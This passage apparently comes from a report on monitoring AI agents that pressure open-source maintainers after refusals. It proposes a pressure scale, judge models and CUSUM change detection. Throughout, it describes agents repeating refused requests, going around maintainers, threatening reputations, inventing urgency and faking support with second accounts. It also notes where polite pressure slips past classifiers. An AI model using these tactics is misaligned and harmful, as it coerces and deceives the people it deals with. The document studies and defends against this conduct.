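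The waiting periods apply to requests that nobody has answered. A contributor who gets a no can revise the patch, correct a misunderstanding or appeal, but a reminder makes little sense because the maintainer has already replied. Dana's agent asked her the same question three days after her second refusal. Waiting three weeks would have been more polite, but the agent would still have been ignoring her answer.

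Automatic closures are an awkward exception. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 12.3% of rejections to inactivity, and quotes a notice that a bot posted seven days after marking a pull request as stale. Nobody had refused that request, so asking a human to look at it would be fair. Bots like this also give an agent a reason to send frequent reminders, since a comment often keeps a request open.

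### How often asking again works

There is little direct evidence on how often a rejected pull request later succeeds. The closest figures come from *An empirical study on declined proposals* (Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues, 2025), which covers proposals to change the Go programming language. Contributors resubmitted 66 of 448 declined proposals (14.7%), which led to 75 new proposals. Go's maintainers declined 40 of these, accepted 19 and had not yet decided on the other 16.

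Among decided proposals, 32% of resubmissions succeeded, compared with 43% of all proposals. A detector that treated every resubmission as pressure would have flagged 19 proposals that the maintainers went on to accept. The count is approximate because Kondo and colleagues identified resubmissions by searching later proposals for a declined proposal's number, and some of the matches may have been related ideas from other people.

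The reason for a refusal also affects whether it makes sense to try again. Go's maintainers declined 59 proposals because too few people would use the feature, and a contributor could answer that with evidence of demand. They declined 51 for breaking the language's principles, a problem that a revision can rarely fix.

The evidence on reminders is stronger but comes from inside one company. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in 147 Microsoft repositories, where a program posted reminders on 8,500 overdue pull requests. These requests stayed open for about 60% less time on average than overdue requests without a reminder, and developers gave positive feedback on 73% of the reminders. This suggests that people can welcome automated reminders, but the program first checked that work on the request had stalled, and it notified only whoever was holding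 it up, who was sometimes the request's author. The people it reminded were also paid to do the work, unlike Dana.

### Comparing each action with the refusal before it

A moderator can ask six questions about any action that follows a rejection. Does it address the stated reason for the rejection? Does it add evidence? Does it stay focused on the work? Does it use the proper route of appeal? Does it respect an explicit request to stop? Does it add audiences, channels or supposed supporters? Dana never told the agent to stop, so the table omits the fifth question.

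| | Day 2: offers a test and a human review | Day 5: asks again | Day 8: invites users to comment | Day 10: e-mails about an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers her reason? | Partly | No | No | No |
| Adds evidence? | Yes, if the test is useful | No | Perhaps, if users describe a real need | No |
| Stays on the work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses the proper route? | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the project has no appeal process | No |
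| Adds an audience or channel? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A moderator can usually learn the most by asking whether an action answers the stated reason, but this works only if someone gave a reason. In most of the slop cases that Raskin and colleagues collected, the maintainers gave none. The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me", which no revision can answer. When a maintainer gives no reason, it is fair for the agent to ask for one, but not to ask five times.

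New evidence counts only if it bears on the objection. MJ Rathbun had measured a real speed-up, but that didn't address the objection that the contributor wasn't human. The maintainer must also be able to check the evidence with reasonable effort, because an agent can produce twenty pages of benchmarks more easily than Dana can read them.

An explicit request to stop is the clearest line between persistence and pressure. If Dana had asked the agent on day 1 not to contact her again, even its helpful offer on day 2 would have been a violation. Reasonable people will still disagree about what such a request covers. "Please stop" under a closed pull request could apply to that pull request or to all contact, and some moderators would allow one formal appeal afterwards. The broad reading is the safer default for an agent, since an operator can ask Dana what she meant if it matters enough.

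Bringing in more people can be fair, as LLVM's advice to go to the developers' list shows. Its fairness depends on whether the new people can review the change or make the decision, or are there mainly to make refusal more embarrassing. If the agent controls the new supporters, as in the AISI case, the action is unfair however polite the comments are.

These answers can conflict, and turning them into a number requires deciding how much each one counts. Four pairs of similar actions show what makes this difficult.

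### A revised patch and a reworded one

A revised patch changes something the reviewer objected to, while a reworded patch offers the same code under a new description. Kernel contributors are supposed to give a changed patch a new version number and mark an unchanged one RESEND. LLVM asks authors to acknowledge every review comment and to say when a new version leaves some feedback unaddressed.

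A moderator can do the same by listing the reviewer's objections and looking for the change that answers each one. Comparing the text of the two versions isn't enough, because a language model can rename every variable and rearrange a function in seconds without changing what the code does. A program that counts altered lines may classify such a patch as thoroughly revised.

Rewording a request can be fair if the refusal rested on a misunderstanding. Kernel contributors don't have to agree with every reviewer, and *Followthrough* advises them to explain what the code really does when a reviewer has misread it.

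An agent may also fail to answer an objection because it is incompetent. In some of the 600 rejected agent pull requests examined in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the agent failed to follow reviewers' explicit instructions even after several rounds of feedback. Moderators could reasonably disagree about how to treat a fourth bad attempt. Although it isn't an escalation, it takes as much of the reviewer's time as a deliberate one would and adds to the cumulative pressure.

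### An appeal to a second maintainer and going round the first

Suppose Dana shared the project with a second maintainer, Ravi. The agent could appeal Dana's decision by asking Ravi to comment under the closed pull request, where she can see the exchange, and explaining why it thinks she was mistaken. It could also open a new pull request and ask Ravi to review it without mentioning that Dana had refused the change. Ravi might then approve something he would have turned down if he had known about her objection, and Dana would have to reopen the argument with her own colleague.

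The best evidence is whether the agent disclosed the earlier refusal; the number of people it contacted is weaker evidence. If no one replied, the agent has no refusal to disclose, and a developer in LLVM's *[RFC] High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update* recommends trying other reviewers in that situation.

MJ Rathbun's published plan included a possible appeal to Matplotlib's other maintainers. By itself, that could have been fair. But the agent had already published its attack on Shambaugh, so his colleagues would have had to consider the appeal while wondering whether it would attack them next.

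Moderators are likely to disagree most about projects with no appeal process. Dana works alone, so there is no Ravi to appeal to, and her forum may be the only place where anyone can question her decision. A single neutral post there could be defensible. The agent can also publish its own copy of the library with the faster function, which open-source licences allow it to do without Dana's involvement.

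### Criticism of a policy and of the person who applied it

MJ Rathbun's article attacked the Matplotlib maintainer Shambaugh personally. An article arguing that Matplotlib should judge code without regard to who wrote it would have been ordinary criticism of a policy, even if it linked to the closed pull request. A simple check is to replace the maintainer's name with "the project" and see how much of the argument still makes sense.

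The check is harder to apply to the accusation that Shambaugh was a hypocrite because Matplotlib had merged his own speed-ups. It is fair to ask whether a maintainer applies a rule consistently, since that concerns how he uses his authority. The accusation was weak because the rule concerned human involvement and Shambaugh is human, but a bad argument about someone's decisions is different from an attack on his character.

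Reasonable judges would disagree about an accurate article that names a maintainer and quotes his public comments. Maintainers of popular software make decisions that affect many people, which is a good reason to allow scrutiny. But many are unpaid, and an article about one refused patch could be among the first things an employer finds about them. In a project like Dana's, it may be impossible to criticise the policy without criticising her, because she wrote it and she alone applies it.

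Checking whether the agent ties its other actions to its request can help distinguish persistence from pressure. If the agent offers to drop the article in exchange for a merge, the article is a threat even if every sentence in it is true.

### An urgent security report and invented urgency

LLVM's exception for urgent patches shows why a monitor can't always treat frequent reminders as pressure. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, two reminders in a week may be too few. But any sender can claim urgency, so LLVM asks senders to explain why a patch is urgent.

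An agent's claim that it has found a security flaw should come with something a maintainer can check, such as a short program that triggers the flaw. If the agent described a change as a small improvement on day 1 and as a critical security fix after the refusal, the moderator should ask what it learned in between. The new description could be honest, since further testing might have exposed the flaw. A private report to the project's security contact is also more credible than a public alarm, which could help attackers if the flaw is real.

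Deadlines are the most contentious part. Security researchers often tell a project when they will publish a flaw. This makes them harder to ignore, but the practice is widely accepted because the software's users are at risk too. For ordinary patches, LLVM tells contributors not to "solicit objections to a patch with a deadline". A Friday deadline can therefore be responsible disclosure when it concerns a security flaw, or an attempt to turn silence into consent when it concerns an ordinary patch.

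Judges would also disagree about cases where the agent exaggerates the severity of a real flaw, and about whether a real danger overrides an explicit request to stop. One private report after such a request seems justified if the evidence is solid. A false alarm may be a mistake rather than a fabrication, but the maintainer still loses hours checking it, so a moderator should look at how well the agent supported its claim before guessing why the agent made it.

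### Course of conduct in harassment law

Harassment law has long had to deal with acts that look minor one at a time. In England and Wales, the UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a person from pursuing a "course of conduct" that they know, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. A course of conduct towards one person requires conduct on at least two occasions. Conduct includes speech, and harassment includes causing alarm or distress.

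Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, a court decides whether someone "ought to know" that their course of conduct amounts to harassment by asking whether a reasonable person with the same information would think it did. The moderator has a similar task with Dana's messages, where that information would include her two refusals. The Act also has a defence for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, which could cover something like fair persistence.

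A later addition to the Act is even closer to the problem of pressuring maintainers. It covers harassing two or more people to persuade someone to do what they have no obligation to do, or not to do what they are entitled to do. Harassing each person once is enough. Dana has no obligation to merge the faster function, so an agent that harassed her and one of her users to get it merged would at least resemble the conduct this provision covers.

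But the threshold for harassment is high. According to Personnel Today, the conduct must be "oppressive and unacceptable". Dana's five messages would probably fall well short, and a platform that waited for messages to reach that level would act too late to help her.

The Act also requires repetition, but not a rise in intensity. Two equally distressing messages could be a course of conduct, while a polite question followed by a mildly unpleasant one wouldn't be harassment. The Act generally doesn't cover a single severe act either. Even its separate offence of *Putting people in fear of violence* requires fear on at least two occasions, though other laws cover single threats.

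The analogy is weakest on who is responsible. The Act concerns what a person knows or ought to know, and an agent isn't a legal person. *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Card and Molloy, 2016) notes that a company can be a defendant in a criminal case under the Act. Employers can also be liable for harassment by their staff. But an agent isn't an employee, and its operator may not have read its messages before they were sent, which is what MJ Rathbun's operator claimed. It is unclear whether a court would judge such an operator by the few reports he read or by the full logs he could have opened.

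### Should agents get fewer attempts than people?

The guides' waiting periods developed among people, for whom asking again takes effort and can be embarrassing. Rejection often discourages them. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (Legay and Decan, 2018) found that rejections led to fewer later contributions in three large GitHub projects. Some people give up without being rejected. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) found that contributors had abandoned 4,450 of 265,325 pull requests in ten popular projects. Abandonment was more likely when the review was long or the contributor was new.

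An agent has no comparable reason to give up unless its instructions or training supply one. Suppose it has 1,000 unanswered pull requests across different projects and sends one reminder a week for each, as LLVM allows. A person who spent five minutes on each reminder would need about 83 hours a week. No maintainer gets more than one reminder a week from this agent, but if 100 such agents each have a request open with Dana, she gets about 14 reminders a day, even though every agent is following the rules.

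There is a strong argument for a stricter limit on agents. The effort of sending a message used to protect maintainers from most repetition, and an explicit rule could replace that protection. For example, an agent could get one follow-up after a rejection, and only if it answers the stated reason. A human who has read the thread would have to take responsibility for any further attempt.

The case for treating agents and people equally starts with the effect on the recipient. Dana loses the same amount of time to a pointless reminder whether a person or a program wrote it, and she benefits equally from a useful correction. Some people may also have good reasons to rely on agents, such as limited English or a disability that makes typing difficult. A low limit on agents could block a valid appeal that the same person could have made by hand.

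A separate limit for AI agents also discourages disclosure if disclosing means fewer attempts. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, contributors already disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. When operators don't disclose, platforms have to guess who is a machine, and they will sometimes restrict a human with a stiff writing style.

Some current limits avoid the guessing by treating people and agents alike. GitHub's cap limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the terminal program Ghostty automatically closes requests from any contributor no maintainer has vouched for. But these rules also shut out human newcomers, who have done nothing to cause the flood of requests.

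The two positions conflict less if everyone faces the same tests for pressure but agents are allowed fewer repeat attempts. A threat counts as pressure whether a person or an agent sends it, and a patch that answers the objection is fair from either. The stricter limit makes most sense as a duty on operators, who know without needing a classifier that they are running an agent. Operators should count attempts across all their agents and accounts, because a limit of one follow-up per account would still let an operator with fifty accounts send fifty. Platforms can't rely on every operator to do this, so they will probably still need caps on all newcomers, even though these will also burden human newcomers.

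## Scoring the pressure in each action

A pressure score is a number from 0 to 5 that measures how intense the pressure is in a single action. A moderator can answer the six questions about one message in a few minutes, but a monitor that follows thousands of interaction histories needs a measure it can compare across actions.

| Score | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdraws the request or accepts the decision | "Understood, I won't raise this again." |
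| 1 | Follows up with new substance | A revised patch that answers the objection |
| 2 | Repeats the request without new substance | "Any chance you could reconsider?" |
| 3 | Goes round the decision-maker or widens the audience | A new pull request to a colleague that leaves out the refusal |
| 4 | Targets the person's motives, guilt or reputation | "Users lose hours every week because of you." |
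| 5 | Threatens, attacks publicly or fabricates support | Praise for the request from the agent's own second account |

This scale is an illustration, and nobody has validated it. Anyone validating it would first have to ask maintainers how much harder each kind of message made it to refuse, because the levels may be in the wrong order.

The scorer, a person or a program, reads the action together with the refusals before it and gives the highest level the action clearly reaches. A comment that offers Dana a useful test and then calls her lazy gets a 4, because the test doesn't cancel the insult. An ordinary opening request gets no score because there is no decision to press against yet, but a threat in a first message still gets a 5.

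As an exception, an open appeal with a new argument scores 1, because a contributor who follows LLVM's advice and writes to the developers' list isn't bypassing anyone. The scale also misses some broken requests. If Dana has told the agent never to contact her again, sending her a revised patch violates that request but still fits level 1, so a monitor should record the violation separately.

The score describes a single action, not the state of the dispute. MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh gets a 5 and the later apology gets a 0, even though Shambaugh says the article stayed online. In the AISI case, the supportive comment from the second account gets a 5 only if the monitor can attribute it to the same agent.

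### Glasl's nine stages

Researchers divided conflicts into levels long before AI agents existed. Friedrich Glasl, who wrote mainly about conflict in business, described nine stages, which Irenees' *Conflict Stages and Dynamics* summarises. The last column is a rough comparison with the pressure score.

| Glasl's stage | What happens | Nearest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardening | Positions stiffen, but both sides still expect a solution | 1 or 2 |
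| 2. Debate | The sides polarise and stereotypes form | 2 |
| 3. Deeds instead of words | Talking seems useless, so each side acts | 3 |
| 4. Images and coalitions | The relationship becomes the problem | 3 or 4 |
| 5. Loss of face | Each side tries to expose the other's "true character" | 4 or 5 |
| 6. Threats | Threats begin, perhaps with isolated violence | 5 |
| 7–9. Destruction | Each side attacks the other's power, then its existence, even at the cost of its own | None |

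The order is similar, which is mildly reassuring. But Glasl describes a relationship that both sides are damaging, while Dana has only said no. An agent can also skip most of the stages. After one refusal, MJ Rathbun went from submitting a pull request to trying to expose Shambaugh's character, without first gathering a coalition.

*On Stages of Conflict Escalation* (Allwood and Ahlsén, 2015) compares Glasl's model with four others and argues that no single number of stages is correct, because different kinds of conflict develop differently. Most of the models fit long and very serious conflicts, and only one of the five includes de-escalation. In the paper's analysis of televised political debates, an irritated reply, a run of angrier attacks and a shouting match all fall within Glasl's "debate" stage. A monitor needs finer distinctions at the mild end, where most exchanges with maintainers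 take place.

There is also no error rate for scoring messages by Glasl's stages. *ZenGen* (2026) includes a task in which a language model predicts a conflict's path through the nine stages, but this differs from scoring a message already sent.

### Toxicity and incivility

Toxicity classifiers have error rates. *How heated is it?* (2022) reports that researchers who study open source usually call a comment toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran ToxiCR, a classifier built for software discussions, on 101.5 million pull request comments. ToxiCR gives each comment a probability of being toxic, and they counted comments scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic.

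They checked 600 of the comments that ToxiCR had flagged and judged 532 of them toxic, or about 89%. On a separate set of sentences from locked GitHub issues, it found 87% of the toxic ones. These are good results for the job ToxiCR does, but it looks for profanity, insults and similar language. Suppose Dana's e-mail on day 10 read:

> Hello Dana, I'm writing an article on how maintainers treat contributors, and your project is one of my examples. I would be grateful for any comment you'd like to add.

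The e-mail contains no insults or swearing, so a toxicity classifier would probably give it a very low score. The pressure comes from the harm the article could do to Dana's reputation and from the two refusals before the e-mail.

The opposite error also happens. Sarker and colleagues count anger at software as a form of toxicity. Their example, a comment that calls a game graphic "beyond horrid" and then offers a possible replacement, scores at most 1 on the pressure scale.

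Even among toxic conversations, those without open hostility are harder to detect. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, gave a large language model 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. It recognised all 696 non-toxic conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. They then had a smaller model label each conversation and score it from 0 to 10 on eight features, including hostility towards a person and escalation, which they defined as growing tension without overt insults. Of the eight scores, escalation was the most useful for predicting where the smaller model's label would be wrong. Hostility towards a person was among the least useful, probably because open hostility is easy to recognise.

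Incivility is broader and can include impatience and irony, so it is closer to pressure. Sarker and colleagues cite a study of rejected Linux patches in which frustration, name-calling and impatience were the most common forms. But an impatient message can be fair, and the e-mail to Dana isn't impatient.

Studies of pushback, meaning interpersonal conflict during code review, cover the right setting. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) treats pushback as one aspect of a wider problem and examines the causes and consequences of conflict as well as its form. Related work on destructive criticism covers harsh feedback from reviewers, which puts pressure on the contributor. Dana is the reviewer, so a detector trained only on those cases might give more weight to her replies than to the agent's messages.

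### Politeness can rise with pressure

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and had people rate their politeness. They then trained a classifier that came close to human performance, using features such as indirectness and deference. The e-mail to Dana has both, in "I would be grateful" and "you might like to add", so the classifier would probably score it as more polite than the agent's plain question on day 5.

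Politeness also depends on status. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win elections to higher positions, and became less polite after winning. If maintainers behave similarly, a monitor that relies on politeness could rate a maintainer's short refusal as the most hostile message in a thread.

A politeness or toxicity score is still worth recording, though it can't replace the pressure score. A sudden fall in courtesy may be a useful warning, and open abuse needs attention regardless of the pressure score.

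### What the text leaves out

Several facts that affect the pressure on Dana don't appear in the words of a message:

- **Time since the last refusal.** A reply after two minutes may mean that the agent didn't consider her reason, but agents answer quickly by default, so speed is weak evidence by itself.
- **Number of channels.** An e-mail after a GitHub comment and a forum post tells Dana that closing one page won't end the matter. Counting channels depends on correct identity links.
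- **Audience size.** The same criticism is harder to ignore in front of 10,000 readers than in front of ten. A platform may know how many people saw a post, while an outsider usually has to guess.
- **Research into the person.** An agent may look up a maintainer's past work to find the right reviewer or to find something embarrassing. The operator's logs can show the search, but outsiders see only what the agent later publishes.

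Similar facts have helped somewhat in predicting toxicity. Sarker and colleagues used nine features of a pull request, including how long the review took, how many rounds it went through and whether the project accepted it. Their models fitted modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 to 0.19, where higher is better. Conversation length looks like a weaker predictor. In the 124,757 conversations that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the median length was four comments for toxic conversations and three for non-toxic ones.

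Repetition belongs in a separate count from the pressure score. If the score rose by a point for every earlier message, an agent that sends the same polite question every Monday would score higher each week, and the monitor would report an escalation created by its own scoring rule.

### One score or several

Conflict researchers often distinguish two ways a conflict can escalate. *Conflict Phases* (2010) calls them intensity and scope, where scope grows as more people join. Irenees similarly distinguishes harsher means from a spread to more issues and participants.

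The 0–5 scale mixes scope and intensity. Level 3 is partly about scope and level 4 is about intensity, so a private insult ranks above a neutral post to 10,000 people. Some maintainers would surely rather receive the insult. Fabricated support is also hard to place on the scale, because it is mainly deception and could be friendly in tone.

Scoring intensity, audience, repetition and deception separately would preserve these differences. But the scorer could make a mistake on any of the four, and someone would still have to decide which combinations should trigger an alarm. A single score is easier to explain to an operator and to track over time. A reasonable compromise is to store the separate facts and use a single score to decide which histories a person should read first.

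Whichever design a monitor uses, the numbers on the scale are ordinal, so they rank actions by pressure but don't measure how far apart they are. Going from 1 to 2 may irritate Dana for a minute, while going from 4 to 5 may make her afraid. The steps need not be equal, so two reminders at level 2 don't add up to an accusation at level 4.

The numbers assigned to the levels affect even simple averages. Suppose one history has scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another has 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and about 2.7, so the first looks worse. If we relabel the levels from 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, they stay in the same order, but the averages for the same messages become 4 and about 6.3, so the second history looks worse.

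*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports averages of this kind for language models in simulated crises. In its neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's mean escalation score rose from 10.15 on the first turn to 26.02 on the fourteenth. The size of that rise depends on how many points each kind of action is worth. The highest score in a history and the number of actions at level 4 or above depend only on the order of the levels, so either is a safer summary for the pressure scale.

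### Dana's five messages scored

Here is Dana's history with the score and some of the facts beside it:

| Day | Action | Days since last refusal | Channels used so far | Who can see it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the pull request | None yet | 1 | Anyone on GitHub | None |
| 2 | Offers a test and a human review | 1 | 1 | Anyone on GitHub | 1 |
| 5 | Asks the same question again | 3 | 1 | Anyone on GitHub | 2 |
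| 8 | Invites users to comment | 6 | 2 | Everyone on the forum | 3 |
| 10 | E-mails about an article | 8 | 3 | Dana | 4 |

The scores for days 2 and 5 follow from the answers to the six questions. The forum post gets a 3 for widening the audience, and the e-mail gets a 4 for targeting Dana's reputation.

Scorers could disagree about the last two scores. A scorer who accepts the forum post as a fair appeal could give it a 1 if it included a new argument. Someone else could read the e-mail as a veiled threat and give it a 5.

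The audience shrinks to one person on day 10, when the score is highest. A monitor that measured pressure by audience size would have shown pressure falling.

### How far people agree

Raters can be consistent and still wrong, but if they can't agree on what a 3 is, a change from 2 to 3 doesn't mean much. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale better, because it gives a bigger penalty to a bigger gap:

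weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each score ten actions and use every level from 1 to 5 twice. They agree on six actions. Their disagreements on the other four are either all between 4 and 5 or all between 1 and 5.

| Measure | Raters mix up 4 and 5 | Raters mix up 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted kappa, penalty = gap | 0.75 | 0 |
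| Weighted kappa, penalty = gap squared | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Plain kappa counts a near miss the same as mistaking a helpful patch for a threat. Weighted versions again assume that the levels are equally spaced, and their results depend on how they penalize disagreements, so anyone who reports a weighted kappa should also report the penalty. Even the 0.9 could hide important disagreements if a platform suspends accounts at level 5 but only warns them at level 4.

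The GitHub toxicity studies give some idea of how much agreement to expect, although they used plain kappa on yes-or-no labels. Sarker and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for whether a flagged comment was toxic. Rahman and colleagues report 0.978 on conversations their system classified as easy and 0.78 on those it flagged as likely to be mislabeled. Courteous pressure would probably resemble the harder group.

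Agreement was far worse when raters had to classify the kind of toxicity in a comment, and Sarker and colleagues report 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Their raters could choose any combination of 11 categories, which makes exact agreement unlikely. The pressure scale asks for only one level, but a rater still has to distinguish between repetition, going around someone, and attacking their motives. Written examples for each level, particularly borderline ones, would probably help more than a longer definition.

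### Language models as judges

People can't score every message on a large platform, so a language model would have to do most of the scoring. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes compared two models' verdicts with human ones on whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and leaked information. The larger model's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, and the smaller model's in 23% to 41%, depending on the language of the task. The smaller model's developer claimed support only for English, and newer models may well do better.

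The model judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. The annotators failed it for what it had already done, while some model judges passed it because it hadn't finished. A judge that scores this way might give the e-mail to Dana a low score because the agent hasn't published anything yet.

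Two models' scores can rank cases similarly and still lead to different conclusions. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored chatbots' replies from 0 to 3 on seven signals. The replies were to simulated users who were becoming emotionally attached to the chatbots. Across all conversations, the rank correlation between the two models' overall scores was 0.80, which many researchers would accept as good agreement. But their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between attached users and a control group.

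The problem was at the low end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 8.9%, mostly giving a 1 instead. Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 applied an allowance for ordinary empathy to all seven signals, though it was written for only three. A pressure judge could make the same mistake with the exception for urgent security reports and excuse every reminder. Fair persistence also turns into repetition at the low end, so a judge that rarely distinguishes a 1 from a 2 would miss the start of many escalations.

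The 0.80 correlation was also inflated because it covered eight very different chatbots. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the average correlation was only 0.47. Similarly, a judge might separate hostile agents from courteous ones well but still be poor at ranking one agent's messages by hostility, which detecting escalation requires.

A second opinion from another model may not catch these errors. Rahman and colleagues flagged every conversation on which two models disagreed, but this caught only 5% of the first model's mistakes. Flagging conversations where the model reported low confidence caught 14%. A separate program that used the eight feature scores caught 69%, which is a good reason to keep detailed scores even if an alarm uses only one number.

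An operator should compare a judge's scores with human scores on complete histories, checking both the ranking and how often the judge uses each level. Changing the judge halfway through a history is risky, because a difference in how the new model scores could look like a change in the agent. The judge needs to see earlier refusals, but it should not see the scores it gave earlier messages, because it may simply continue the trend. Using a model to judge a full thread at once raises further problems.

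### Blunt and non-native writers

Suppose a human contributor writes to Dana: "Your test is wrong. See line 40. You must merge the fixed version." The message identifies an error and supplies a correction, so it deserves a 1. "You must" may be an order, or the contributor may have learned English as a third language and mean that the fix is important. An agent could threaten Dana's reputation in perfect, grateful English. A scorer that relies on tone would therefore overestimate the pressure in the contributor's message and underestimate the pressure in the agent's.

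The evidence for this bias is indirect. Seah and colleagues found that models and people disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but that result concerns the language of the task, not imperfect English. Rahman and colleagues tested ToxiShield, a recent toxicity detector for software discussions, and found that it often flagged isolated frustration without considering the surrounding discussion. In two of the seven conversations that their own system wrongly labelled toxic, a user was impatient about an unresolved bug. Neither result shows how a pressure judge would score a non-native writer, but both suggest that bluntness can worsen a writer's score.

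An operator can test for the bias by taking messages that people have already scored and rewriting each one in blunt, polished and non-native English, without changing what it asks or threatens. The judge then scores all the versions, and the scores should stay the same. If a helpful correction moves from 1 to 4 when it is reworded bluntly, the judge is treating bluntness as pressure.

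## Detecting a rise in the scores

The agent's four follow-ups to Dana scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, which most people would see as a rise. A monitor needs a stricter rule, because scores also vary by chance, and among thousands of ordinary histories some will end on high scores. Methods from change detection, a branch of statistics, monitor a sequence and raise an alarm when its behaviour appears to have shifted.

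Running an ordinary significance test after every message would cause too many false alarms. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that such tests assume a fixed number of observations, so checking again after each new one makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Sequential tests account for repeated checking.

### From Wald's test to Page's running total

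In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test for factory inspection that compares two explanations after every observation. For an agent's scores, the explanations could be ordinary persistence and a pressure campaign. Each score has a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable that score is in a campaign than in ordinary persistence. Wald's test adds up these ratios and stops when the total is high enough to accept a campaign as the explanation or low enough to accept ordinary persistence.

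But Wald's test assumes that the same explanation holds for every message. If an agent behaves well for twenty messages and then turns hostile, the test may already have ended with the agent cleared. If the test is still running, the total may be so far below zero that the first hostile messages only bring it back toward zero.

In 1954 E. S. Page of Cambridge published a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the mean moves to 2 after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is then

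½(x − 1)² − ½(x − 2)² = x − 1.5

and the running total after each score is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x − 1.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h. Here is the calculation for six scores:

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| x − 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

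With h = 4, the alarm comes at the fifth event, before any score has reached 4. If the scores had been 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the total would have moved between 0 and 0.5 and never set off the alarm.

The CUSUM total equals the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting points (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026), so we don't need to guess when the change began. The last reset to zero gives an estimate of when it began, which in this example is just after the first event.

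In Dana's history the total goes 0, 0.5, 2, 4.5, so the e-mail on day 10 raises the alarm. A rule that raised an alarm at any score of 4 would have been just as fast. CUSUM is most useful when moderate scores accumulate over many messages, but Dana's agent sent only four after her first refusal.

### When a steady score sets off the alarm

Suppose the agent sends Dana the same reminder every morning. Each one scores 2 and adds 0.5 to the total, which reaches 4 on the eighth morning and sets off the alarm, even though the intensity never rose. This happens because eight scores of 2 look more like the campaign, which has a mean of 2, than like ordinary persistence. A platform may well want to know about eight pointless reminders, but it should label the alarm as cumulative pressure, not escalation.

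The calculation also treats the steps on the pressure scale as equal, although the levels only rank actions. A better version would calculate each level's log-likelihood ratio from how often that level occurs. The frequencies below are invented and leave out withdrawals, which score 0.

| Score | Share of ordinary follow-ups | Share of follow-ups in campaigns | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
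| 1 | 60% | 20% | −1.10 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 7% | 25% | +1.27 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15% | +1.79 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% | +3.00 |

With these numbers, repeated reminders add nothing, and relabelling the levels makes no difference. The six scores in the first example set off the alarm at the sixth event instead of the fifth, and Dana's history reaches only 3.1, so it sets off no alarm. However, someone has to estimate the campaign column from real campaigns, and very few detailed records of them exist.

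### What a lower false-alarm rate costs

A CUSUM with threshold h goes at least e^h ordinary events, on average, before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a more general version of this bound. At h = 4 the minimum average is about 55 events, so a platform with a million ordinary events a day could get up to about 18,000 false alarms a day.

The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because e^h is only a lower bound on the average number of events between them. For normally distributed scores, a standard approximation gives about 340 events between false alarms, or roughly 3,000 false alarms a day. Software such as *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024) can calculate these intervals more exactly. If a typical history has ten events and one history in 1,000 is a campaign, a million events contain about 100 campaigns. Even if the monitor caught every campaign,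 only about 3% of its alarms would be right.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true alarms. Once the mean score has risen to 2, the total grows by only 0.5 per event on average.

| Threshold h | False alarms per million ordinary events, at most | Estimate for normal scores | Typical delay after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 8 events |
| 8 | 335 | 52 | 16 events |
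| 12 | 6 | 1 | 24 events |
| 18.4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 37 events |

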